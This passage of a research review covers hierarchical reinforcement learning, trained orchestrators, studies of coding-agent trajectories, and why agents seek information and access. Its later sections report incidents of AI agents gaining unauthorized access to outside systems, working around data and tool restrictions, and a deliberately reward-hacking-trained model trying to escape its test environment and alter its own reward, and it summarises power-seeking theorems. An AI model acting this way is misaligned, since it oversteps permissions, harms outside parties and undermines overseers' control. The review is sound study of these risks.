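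Finally, the researchers gave flat agents better ways to explore:

- **Explore & Exploit** trained one agent on the task and another to reach random locations. It regularly chose which of them would act for the next few steps, picking the task agent 80% of the time.
- **Switching Ensemble** trained five agents on the task and regularly picked one at random to act.

Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Neither had an upper level that learned to choose subgoals.

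Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of hierarchy's benefit came from exploration. They did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks, which is the main reason to use option discovery. They also found that separate networks for reaching locations and for solving the task worked better than a combined one, so some separation was useful even without an upper level.

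This conclusion helps explain why language-model agents might need hierarchy less than robots do. A pretrained model rarely has to explore by choosing random tokens, because it has already learned sensible ways to begin. It may still need help when a task requires a combination of steps that it almost never produces, as in the coloured courses on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

### Options trained for 30 billion steps

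Until recently, hierarchical methods had hardly been tried at large scale, partly because they ran too slowly. Flat agents run efficiently on graphics processors because one network can process many games at once. This is harder with a hierarchical agent because different games may be using different options at the same moment, each with its own reward.

Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, solved this by putting all the options and the upper level into a single network, with an extra input indicating which of them the network should act as. Their method, SOL, processed 43,000 steps a second in the dungeon game NetHack, or 86% of the speed of a comparable flat agent. Earlier hierarchical methods ran at between 55 and 1,200 steps a second. SOL took about two weeks to process the study's 30 billion steps, which would have taken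 option-critic more than 12 years at its measured speed of 75 steps a second.

The NetHack agent had two options. One earned a pseudo-reward for increasing the game score, and the other for regaining health. The upper level received the score as its reward and chose both an option and how long to run it. The researchers compared this agent with three others:

| Agent | Upper level | Health reward | Result on NetHack |
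|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | No | No | Lower |
| Flat with both rewards | No | Yes | About the same as the flat agent |
| Hierarchical with score only | Yes | No | About the same as the flat agent |
| SOL | Yes | Yes | Highest, and still rising after 30 billion steps |

In this comparison, the hierarchy and the health reward helped only when combined. Henaff and colleagues suggest that a constant reward for health discouraged the flat agent from fighting and exploring, since both can reduce health. SOL's upper level could pursue health when the agent was weak and ignore it otherwise. A subgoal that does harm as a permanent part of the reward can therefore help when a separate level decides when to pursue it.

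Simpler tests gave similar results. In one, the agent earned a small reward for collecting gold and 20 points for reaching a staircase before time ran out. The best possible score was 28. SOL came close, while the other agents stayed at 20 or 23 even with further training. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from its goal, SOL succeeded about 70% of the time and the others never did. However, flat agents solved all the standard mazes in the same collection with enough training, so the researchers had to design a harder one to show a difference.

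The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers chose the subgoals in the NetHack runs by hand. They also tested an automatic method on two smaller games, including the one with the staircase. It rewarded each option for visiting states that distinguished it from the other options. Agents trained this way learned more slowly than SOL with hand-picked rewards, but ended at about the same level and well above the flat agents. Nobody has yet shown that such automatic subgoals work as well in the full game.

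Two-level systems are more established in robotics. Henaff and colleagues describe several in which engineers train skills separately, then train a controller to coordinate them. This approach has worked on real and simulated robots, but the robot must be able to practise each skill from a wide range of starting positions. That is difficult when it can only reach those positions by using its other skills.

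### Kimi K2.5's trained orchestrator

In language-model systems, the upper level is usually an orchestrator. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which an orchestrator creates subagents during a task, gives each one a role, a model, tools and instructions, and combines their results. The subagents can work in parallel. A developer can build such a system with prompts alone, so the use of subagents does not show that the orchestrator was trained to divide tasks.

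Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, trained a model that breaks complex tasks into subproblems and works on them concurrently, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). According to Kimi's announcement, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents, which make up to 1,500 tool calls between them. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, while the subagents' weights stay fixed. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a description of a later version, explains that this makes training more stable and makes it clearer which part of the system was responsible for a result.

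The orchestrator tended to do everything through a single agent even though it could create more. Moonshot calls this serial collapse, and it resembles the way learned options degenerate. Moonshot countered it with extra rewards:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it when they complete their subtasks. Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the weights on r_parallel and r_finish are both 0.2 early in training. An orchestrator that solves the task alone earns 1. If it solves the task with subagents that all finish their work, it earns 1.4. If it creates many subagents that achieve nothing and the task fails, it earns 0.2. The r_finish term discourages the orchestrator from creating subagents merely to collect the reward for parallel work. Moonshot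 reduced both weights to zero during training, so eventually only the result counted.

Moonshot also measured the length of a run in critical steps, which count the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent at each stage:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 20, the stage counts as 22 critical steps, although the system took 44 in total. Splitting the 20-step job equally between two subagents would reduce the count to 14. Adding a subagent for an unrelated 5-step job instead would leave the count at 22.

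Kimi reports that both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training, and that the swarm finished tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This is good evidence that hierarchy can save time on tasks that split into independent parts, such as searching many websites. There is less room for parallel work in a task such as finding a fault, repairing it and testing the repair. The speed comparison is weaker evidence that hierarchy makes learning easier, because it measures how fast the finished system runs.

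The design also depends on flat training. Each subagent can already search or write code, and the orchestrator learns to assign that work. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise obtained recombinable subgoals only when they froze the network beneath the upper level. In both systems, explicit hierarchy coordinated abilities that the model had acquired without it.

Moonshot has continued to use the method. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* reports the same training procedure for a swarm of up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Users can run the swarm with a model called K3 Swarm.

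### What other developers disclose

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) looked for other cases in papers and company documents up to 4 May 2026. Among the developers of the industrial systems surveyed, only Kimi's had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The survey covers 84 selected sources, so it could have missed a system, and other companies may have trained orchestrators this way without disclosing it.

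OpenAI's Codex lets users manage several software agents at once, and Anthropic's Claude Code has a lead agent that assigns work to subagents. In one Anthropic project, sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel over about 2,000 sessions to build a C compiler of roughly 100,000 lines. The documents on these systems describe how they operate, but not whether the companies trained the models to coordinate.

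| System | Hierarchy in its disclosed training | Structure supplied in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | None | Intermediate rewards and fixed purchase lists |
| AlphaStar | Disputed | Human-defined structure, according to Klissarov and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No separate level that selects subgoals | Depends on the harness |
| Kimi K2.5 | Orchestrator trained to create and direct subagents | Harness that runs the subagents |
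| OpenAI Codex | Undisclosed | Parallel agents |
| Claude Code | Undisclosed | Built-in and user-defined subagents |

Researchers who train orchestrators have not trained every decision in the hierarchy. Zhang found no method in the survey that explicitly used reinforcement learning to teach a system when to stop, which is what an option's termination rule determines. It is also hard to tell whether creating a subagent was worthwhile, because a run in which the orchestrator created one does not show what would have happened from the same point if it had carried on alone.

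Academic work on the problem has continued since the survey. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator that repeatedly proposes an intermediate objective, divides it into subtasks and assigns each to a suitable agent. This is fully explicit subgoal selection, with the subgoals written in ordinary language.

A hierarchy can also come from the harness rather than from training. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a harness in which an orchestrator directs coding agents on open-ended optimization problems. With a budget of $50 per task, it beat another multi-agent system on 10 of 15 tasks and tied on 2. Both systems used several agents, so this does not show that either would beat a single agent.

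In a simplified version, the orchestrator could only choose which earlier solution a subagent should improve, not suggest how. The researchers used a stronger model for this role because the subagents' model struggled with it. Whether a hierarchy in the harness helps therefore depends partly on what its orchestrator learned in training.

### Explicit subgoals in small language models

The most direct comparisons of flat and hierarchical training in language-model agents use small models. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) first found that the successful runs of flat agents tended to fall into segments, each with its own subgoal. An agent that had to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, for example, would find the cup, clean it and then put it away. Flat training had thus produced recognizable subgoals, but the agents sometimes abandoned a subgoal before completing it or repeated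 actions that did not work.

HiPER makes these segments explicit. At each turn, a single language model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then its current subgoal, then an action. After KEEP it must copy the previous subgoal, while after SWITCH it writes a new one. Training assigns separate credit to the three parts. The credit for the switching decision is:

A = (q − β) × (value of choosing a new subgoal − value of continuing with the old one)

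Here *q* is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it did not, and β is the probability it assigned to switching. Suppose a new subgoal is worth 0.7, the old one is worth 0.5, and β is 0.4. Switching receives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and keeping receives −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08, so training makes a switch more likely in that situation.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 97.4% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO, the best flat method. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 83.3% and 75.2%. HiPER also learned faster, passing 80% on ALFWorld in about 50 training steps, while two other flat methods took about 140.

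Some of this gain came from asking the model to write down its subgoals. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO completed 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks using its usual prompt and 91.1% using HiPER's format, while HiPER itself completed 95.3%. The format therefore accounted for about half of the difference, and hierarchical credit assignment probably accounted for much of the rest. GRPO, another flat method, did slightly worse with the format, falling from 71.1% to 69.8%.

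An agent with an explicit hierarchy can still behave much like a flat one. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained HiPER with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. By the end of training on ALFWorld, on 55% of all turns the agent replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. If an agent writes a new subgoal before every action, each subgoal does little more than describe the next action.

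Their remedy, STAC, subtracts 0.1 from the credit for switching when the subgoal has lasted only one turn, and from the credit for keeping a subgoal that has lasted at least eight. This resembles the deliberation cost for options, but it also discourages keeping a subgoal too long. On ALFWorld, STAC reduced premature switching to 7% of turns, and subgoals lasted about four turns on average. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed at each method's best checkpoint, averaged over three training runs.

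| Model | Test | GRPO (flat) | GiGPO (flat) | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | ALFWorld | 37.5 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| | WebShop | 44.7 | 51.3 | 61.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ALFWorld | 7.8 | 12.5 | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| | WebShop | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 17.6 |

Success rose as subgoals became more persistent, but only up to a point. When the penalty increased from 0.1 to 0.4 for the Qwen model on ALFWorld, premature switching fell further, to 2% of turns, but success also fell, from 91.4% to 87.5%. Some changes of plan after a single turn are evidently useful.

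HiPER beat the better flat method by 24 percentage points on ALFWorld even though it often replaced its subgoals immediately. Long-lasting subgoals therefore cannot explain its whole advantage, and writing a subgoal before acting may help even when the subgoal is short-lived.

The comparison between HiPER and STAC warrants caution. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set HiPER's optional penalties related to keeping subgoals to zero. Using them might have achieved some of the same improvement. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that HiPER switched often early in training and then settled into longer segments. The comparison also uses only three runs per method, although the gains in the Llama experiments were large.

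It is unclear whether the advantage over flat training would hold in a frontier model. On ALFWorld, HiPER's lead over GiGPO fell from 8.6 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 6.6 with the 7-billion one, but there was little room left for improvement. HiPER failed about 65% less often than GiGPO with the smaller model and 72% less often with the larger one. On WebShop, its lead grew from 4 points to about 8. The advantage was therefore not disappearing over this range, but even the larger model is far smaller than frontier models, and each test covers one narrow kind of task.

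### Skills and subagents stored outside the weights

Language-model agents can also reuse behaviour stored outside their weights, in a skill library of saved instructions or programs that they load when needed. For example, a skill for publishing a website might list the commands to run and the checks to make afterwards. Kimi's coding tool can find a user's existing skills and bring them into its own working environment.

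A saved skill has roughly the same parts as an option. Its description indicates when to use it, its instructions act as a policy, and its final checks indicate when to stop. But the model reads and interprets a skill, so it can depart from the instructions if something unexpected happens, which gives it some protection against the problem of the sticking door.

Writing down a skill can also take much less compute than learning an option. Suppose an agent needs 30,000 tokens to work out how to publish a website, and another 10,000 to record what it learned in a file. If following those instructions takes 5,000 tokens, the next use saves 25,000, more than the agent used to write them. The agent needs no further training, and a different model may be able to use the same file. The saving shrinks if the agent has to search through hundreds of skills to find the right one, or if the website's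 software changes and the instructions become wrong.

Subagents can store recurring subgoals in a similar way. Claude Code comes with subagents called Explore and Plan, and users can define others. When engineers provide a subagent for exploring, they have already decided that gathering information will be useful across many tasks. To find out which subgoals the model itself has acquired, researchers would need to test it without these aids.

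Such storage weakens the contrast between flat and hierarchical systems. A developer can train a model entirely one token at a time and then place it in a harness that stores named, reusable subroutines. The model provides general competence, and people or other agents write the hierarchy as text.

### Why adoption is low

Explicit hierarchy is often unnecessary for competence, though it can still speed up learning or raise the final score. Its low adoption could reflect that it isn't needed, a view supported by OpenAI Five and by the finding that flat agents with better exploration could match hierarchical ones. But the NetHack and HiPER experiments show that flat training falls short of achievable performance, at least in smaller systems.

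Hierarchy may also have seen little adoption because it was slow and difficult to train. Until SOL, training a hierarchical agent on billions of steps was at least forty times slower than training a flat one. Developers also had to choose or discover the subgoals and keep the hierarchy from collapsing, so they could reasonably use the same computing power for more flat training instead. Low adoption in those years is therefore weak evidence about how well hierarchy would have worked at equal scale, because few people had the resources to run the comparison.

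Small experiments have since become cheap. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial on building and training groups of agents, includes an example that takes about five hours on two GPUs and costs roughly $50. Cost is still a plausible obstacle at frontier scale, where each training attempt may involve hundreds of tool calls.

The explanation that best fits language-model agents is that they often get hierarchy in another form. Pretraining gives a model many useful steps, written plans help it keep track of subgoals, and the harness provides subagents and saved skills. A laboratory with all of these gains less from an algorithm that discovers options from scratch. Moonshot's decision to train an orchestrator suggests that learning how to divide the work could still help.

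Progress on long tasks does not settle whether explicit hierarchy helps in large systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation organization METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR estimates that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

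The companies have mostly not disclosed how they trained these models, so time horizons measure agents' progress on long tasks but do not identify the training method behind it. If the models are flat, hierarchical training is not needed even for work that takes a person several days. The same results would count in favour of hierarchy if the developers trained the models to plan in segments or direct subagents.

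## How regularly language-model agents seek information and access

Developers rarely disclose how they trained their agents, but researchers can count the actions the agents take. Finding information and gaining access to systems, data or tools should be steps in almost any task. Researchers have measured how often agents search and read in well over 100,000 recorded runs. There is much less evidence on access, and it comes mainly from incident reports.

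### Why information is useful in most tasks

The value of information is the amount by which learning something before a decision raises the expected return:

value of information = expected return if the agent learns first − expected return if it chooses now

Suppose a program has a fault, and one of two fixes is right. The more likely fix has a 0.6 probability of being right, and the agent gets a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Applying that fix immediately gives an expected return of 0.6. A check that reveals the right fix raises the expected return to 1, so it is worth running if the penalty for running it is below 0.4. If the agent already knows which fix is right, the check doesn't raise the expected return.

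A less reliable check is worth less. If it points to the right fix 90% of the time, following it succeeds 90% of the time, so it is worth 0.3. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because a result pointing to the initially less likely fix only makes the two fixes equally likely, which gives the agent no reason to change its choice.

Information also loses value when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose the agent can try the fix more likely to work and switch to the other if it fails, and a failed attempt reduces its return by 0.1. Its expected return without the check is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, so the check is worth only 0.04.

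An agent that starts work on an unfamiliar program usually does not know which file contains the fault. Reading a file takes little effort compared with fixing a wrong edit, so any competent agent should search and read before it changes anything. It could do this by following a stored subroutine or by working out each time whether reading is useful.

### Why access is useful for many goals

A password, permission or new tool lets an agent achieve more outcomes, even if it provides no information about the agent's task. An agent that can log in to a website's server, for example, can repair the site, back it up or publish a page, whichever the task requires.

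Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved two theorems about keeping options open. They define a state's power, roughly, as the value an optimal agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the first theorem as follows. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for any discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1:

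Power(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ Power(s′, γ)

F(s) is the set of futures that the agent can choose among from state *s*. It contains a copy of F(s′) if relabelling the states would turn part of it into F(s′). The symbol ≥ₘₒₛₜ means that, for any probability distribution over reward functions, *s* has more power than *s*′ at least as often as the reverse across all the ways of shuffling which states get which rewards.

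The second theorem compares two actions. Suppose the futures that follow the first action contain a copy of those that follow the second, and the agent cannot reach either group of states by doing something else. Then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across the shuffles.

For example, an agent can log in, which leads to a choice of three final states, or continue as a guest, which leads to one. We can assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states in 24 ways. Logging in is optimal in 18 of them, and continuing as a guest is optimal in the 6 that give the guest state a reward of 4. The core of the proof is that, in any of those 6, swapping the guest state's reward with that of any state reached by logging in makes logging in optimal.

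The result depends on the symmetry. If logging in takes one extra step and the discount factor γ is 0.5, the rewards available after logging in count for half as much. Continuing as a guest is then better in 12 of the 24 cases, logging in is better in 6, and the other 6 are ties. The theorem does not cover this case because the login route no longer contains a copy of the guest route.

The theorems are also based on counts of possible reward functions, not of the tasks people actually set. If most users only want to read a page, guest access will usually be enough. The theorems also describe optimal policies, which trained agents may not have. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers whose objectives can be switched within a family of goals, but Turner's view is that trained policies do not optimize reward.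 The theorems explain why access would help with many goals, but they do not predict how often a language model will seek it.

### Recurring steps in software repair

Most studies of agents' trajectories (recorded runs) concern software repair. The agent receives a description of a bug and a copy of the program, and hidden tests usually determine whether its fix works.

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 120 trajectories, 40 from each of three agents, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They sorted actions into eight categories: explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain. They assigned familiar tools to categories automatically and labelled the remaining actions by hand. About 8% fitted no category.

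Generating fixes accounted for 23% of actions, running tests and explaining for 20% each, and exploring for 18%. The order of actions varied more across agents. In the first fifth of each run, half of OpenHands' actions were exploring and searching. In the last fifth, 75% were fixing, reproducing the fault or testing. Half of RepairAgent's actions were already generating fixes and running tests in the first fifth of each run. AutoCodeRover searched for the fault, located it and applied a fix, typically without reproducing the fault first or testing the result.

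Ceka and colleagues found a similar pattern in five agents, whose central steps included locating the fault and writing a test that reproduces it, according to *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026).

The largest study, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), analysed 143,209 trajectories from 117 models, using fixed rules to sort every tool call into one of ten categories. To check the rules, six frontier models labelled 500 actions. Where at least five models agreed on the type of action, the rules gave the same label 82.4% of the time. The rules were more reliable at identifying reading than at identifying which kind of file an edit changed.

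The table shows some of the results on 110 shared tasks. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons. The generic harness mainly gives the model a command line, while Claude Code has dedicated tools for reading and editing.

| Model | Harness | Effort | Actions per run | Reading files | Editing files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Generic | High | 33.2 | 25.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | Low | 31.3 | 23.2% | 19.9% |
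| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | High | 39.8 | 23.9% | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | Extra high | 54.4 | 25.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Generic | Medium | 24.2 | 26.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Generic | Extra high | 43.4 | 27.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Generic | Medium | 12.8 | 30.3% | 12.3% |

The longest runs in the table contain more than four times as many actions as the shortest, but reading makes up 23% to 30% of actions in every row. These figures exclude searching and listing files, so the total share of actions that gather information is higher. Opus 4.8 took about 23 more actions per run at extra high effort than at low effort, and exploring and reading accounted for nearly 13 of them.

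### Differences between successes and failures

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three agents in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* and found that failed runs tend to be longer and vary more in length. But length is a poor guide to what went wrong, because an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of attempts will have longer failed runs by design. In Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, RepairAgent averaged 22 iterations when it succeeded and 40, its limit, when it failed.

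Difficult faults also produce longer runs and more failures. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,000 trajectories with estimates of how long a person would need for each repair. Agents generally put more work into repairs that would take a person longer. For three of the four models, successful and failed runs differed clearly on most measures of the agent's path. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, partly because it kept testing repairs that were already correct.

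Majgaonkar and colleagues found that agents had identified the right files in 72% to 81% of failed runs, so failed runs do not usually lack exploration. The order of steps was a better indicator of whether a run succeeded. Bouzenia and Pradel counted sequences of four consecutive actions and found that successful runs mixed gathering information, fixing and testing. RepairAgent's failed runs often contained several fixes in a row, while OpenHands' contained repeated searches or cycles of fixing and testing. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of actions repeated the previous one, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. These figures are rough because each agent had only about ten successful runs.

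Counting searches cannot show whether an agent has responded to the value of information. An agent might sensibly repeat a search because the first one found nothing, or it might repeat one needlessly when it already has what it needs.

### What the harness and the task contribute

Before we attribute these patterns to subroutines in a model's weights, we have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the harness supplying the plan. According to Liu and colleagues, SWE-agent's prompt suggests locating the fault, patching it and then validating the patch. RepairAgent's harness requires a test after every fix.

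Studies that vary the harness and the model separately give better evidence. Bouzenia and Pradel's three agents differed in both model and harness, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Liu and colleagues ran each of four models in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. Paths were generally more complex in OpenHands, which has more detailed instructions. In one case, the same DeepSeek model repaired the same fault in both harnesses. In OpenHands it ran tests to find the fault, read related files and tested its repair, while in SWE-agent it looked at a few files, made one edit and submitted it untested.

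Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, measured the harness's effect directly. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, applied reinforcement learning to some copies, and ran the resulting models in several harnesses. They compared how often the models searched, edited, tested and so on using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap. For example, an agent that divides its actions equally between searching and editing differs by about 0.15 bits from one that searches 90% of the time, and by about 0.003 bits from one that searches 56% of the time.

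Changing the harness shifted the distribution by 0.17 to 0.35 bits, while reinforcement learning shifted it by no more than 0.0029 bits within any harness. However, this training also hardly improved the model's performance, with average gains below one percentage point. The experiment shows that a harness can greatly change a small model's behaviour, but it provides little evidence about what longer or more successful reinforcement learning would do.

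Failures may also depend on the harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports 300 runs that combined three harnesses, two models and 50 tasks from a command-line benchmark. Each harness had its own pattern of failures, which was similar for both models. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, although success rates differed by at most eight percentage points.

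Badertdinov and Golubev's results suggest that the harness affects how a frontier model reads more than how much it reads. At high effort, Opus 4.8 devoted 25.8% of its actions to reading in the generic harness and 23.9% in Claude Code. The slightly older Opus 4.7 used a built-in reading tool for 5.5% of its reads in the generic harness and 90.5% in Claude Code. The model reached much the same subgoal with whichever tools it had. The comparison covers very few models, though, and Le and colleagues' model succeeded on fewer than 10% of tasks, so its behaviour may be less settled than a frontier model's.

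Models also behave differently in the same harness. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions or tests. Two halves of the same agent's runs differed this much in only 6.4% of comparisons. The harness therefore cannot explain all the variation, and the result is evidence against a single routine that every competent agent follows.

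| Study | Models compared in the same harness | Harnesses compared with the same model | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzenia and Pradel | None | None | Software repair |
| Liu and colleagues | Four | Two | Software repair |
| Le and colleagues | Variants of one small model | Several | Software repair |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | Two | Three | Command-line tasks |
| Badertdinov and Golubev | More than 100 | Two, for a few models | Software repair, with a smaller set in five programming languages |

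The structure of the task is harder to rule out as an explanation, because these studies mostly cover one kind of work. The four steps explore, reproduce, edit and test can occur in 24 orders. But the agent has to find the relevant code and reproduce the fault before editing, and it can only test the repair afterwards. Only two orders meet these conditions, one starting with explore and the other with reproduce. An agent that chose between them at random would produce the sequence explore, reproduce, edit, test half the time. The conditions are the same in every programming language, so finding similar patterns in Go and Python does little to exclude this explanation. The household agents described earlier faced a similar constraint, because they had to find a cup before cleaning it.

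Optional steps are better evidence of recurring subgoals than steps the task requires, but agents take them less regularly. Many agents skip reproducing the fault or testing the repair. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 reviewed its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at extra high effort. Only the effort setting changed, so this check is not a fixed part of the model's routine. The model could still have a subroutine for it that it uses only when it has more room to reason.

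The trajectory studies show that agents regularly gather information, but they are weak evidence that agents have stored subroutines. For stronger evidence, researchers would need to remove the plan from the prompt, change the tools, and use tasks whose steps work equally well in several orders.

### Reports of unrequested access

These studies provide much less evidence about how regularly agents seek access. Bouzenia and Pradel and Badertdinov and Golubev do not include gaining access in their action categories. In a software repair test, the agent usually starts with permission to read and change everything in an isolated copy of the program, so further access would rarely help.

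The available counts come from developers and testers who looked for agents that had exceeded their permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the cyberattack safeguards in Anthropic's general releases were off.

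A second set of figures suggests a far lower frequency. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe.

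Anthropic counted three incidents of unauthorized access in 141,000 transcripts, or about 0.002%. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of the figure from the British tests, but the two percentages measure different things. The British figure counts runs with any unsanctioned action that affected someone outside the test, and every run in that exercise had internet access. In the transcripts Anthropic reviewed, internet access was only a possibility. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents seek access in ordinary use.

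Both sets of tests also required the agents to gain access, because in a capture-the-flag exercise the agent has to get into a simulated system and retrieve protected data. The agents' error was to pursue that access in the wrong place. In the incidents that Anthropic identified, the testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet connection. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in one incident the model tried eight times to leave an exercise that had become impossible. It could not leave, and it kept looking for ways to complete the exercise. The model might have acted differently if it had been able to stop.

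Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is more relevant to recurring subgoals, because it includes tasks in which access was only a means to something else. Two of its four categories of cases involve working around restrictions on data or on the model's own tools. Others do not clearly involve access, such as submitting a form the model should have left unsent. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish the task as given. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

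We would expect this pattern if agents treated access as a subgoal, but the report gives examples rather than a rate. Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, according to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」*, a Japanese news report. An action with a 0.1% chance in each run has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs. A list of examples can therefore grow simply because a developer runs more tests or searches the records more carefully.

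A behavior's rate per completion can be much lower than its rate per run. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety assessment of its earlier Mythos Preview model, reports that the model circumvented a restriction in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response, and an agent may produce dozens in a run. If every run had 50 completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean an average of one circumvention in every 200 runs.

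OpenAI has published reports of similar incidents. Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an unreleased model that could not obtain some data and used access that nobody had given it. OpenAI cautioned that its six reports described individual cases and did not measure frequency. The company also tests whether agents bypass explicit refusals, but those results may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

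### Evidence from changing the training

The strongest evidence that training can produce access-seeking comes from an experiment by Anthropic. @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real reinforcement-learning environments in which a model had obtained, or could obtain, reward without doing the task as intended. In simulations, the trained model tried to leave its test environment, gain access to other systems and alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved this way to a similar degree.

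The comparison with the earlier version of the model makes it unlikely that the prompt, the tools or the structure of the simulated tasks alone caused the behavior. In line with this, Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

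The experiment leaves two questions open. The first is whether reward strengthened a tendency the model had inherited from human text. The second is whether training gave the model a reusable way of gaining access or only made it more willing to break rules in general. The decoding, intervention and reuse tests described earlier could help settle the second question.

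## Whether recurring steps are valued for themselves or worked out afresh

An agent that searches before every edit may have learned to treat searching as worthwhile in general, or it may work out each time that a search will help with the current task. The two kinds of agent behave alike while searching is useful, but the first may keep searching when it no longer helps.

### Competing views of learned subgoals

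Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed to explain how human values form, implies that people come to value useful steps for themselves. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by a research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The brain credits the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, and the person becomes more likely to have those thoughts in similar situations. Pope and Turner call each of these learned influences on decisions a shard.

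An agent trained by reward could develop in the same way. If it often logs in to a server shortly before completing a task, reward strengthens its tendency to log in, and the agent may later log in to servers without working out what the access is for. Shards depend on the situation, so shard theory does not predict that the agent will seek access everywhere.

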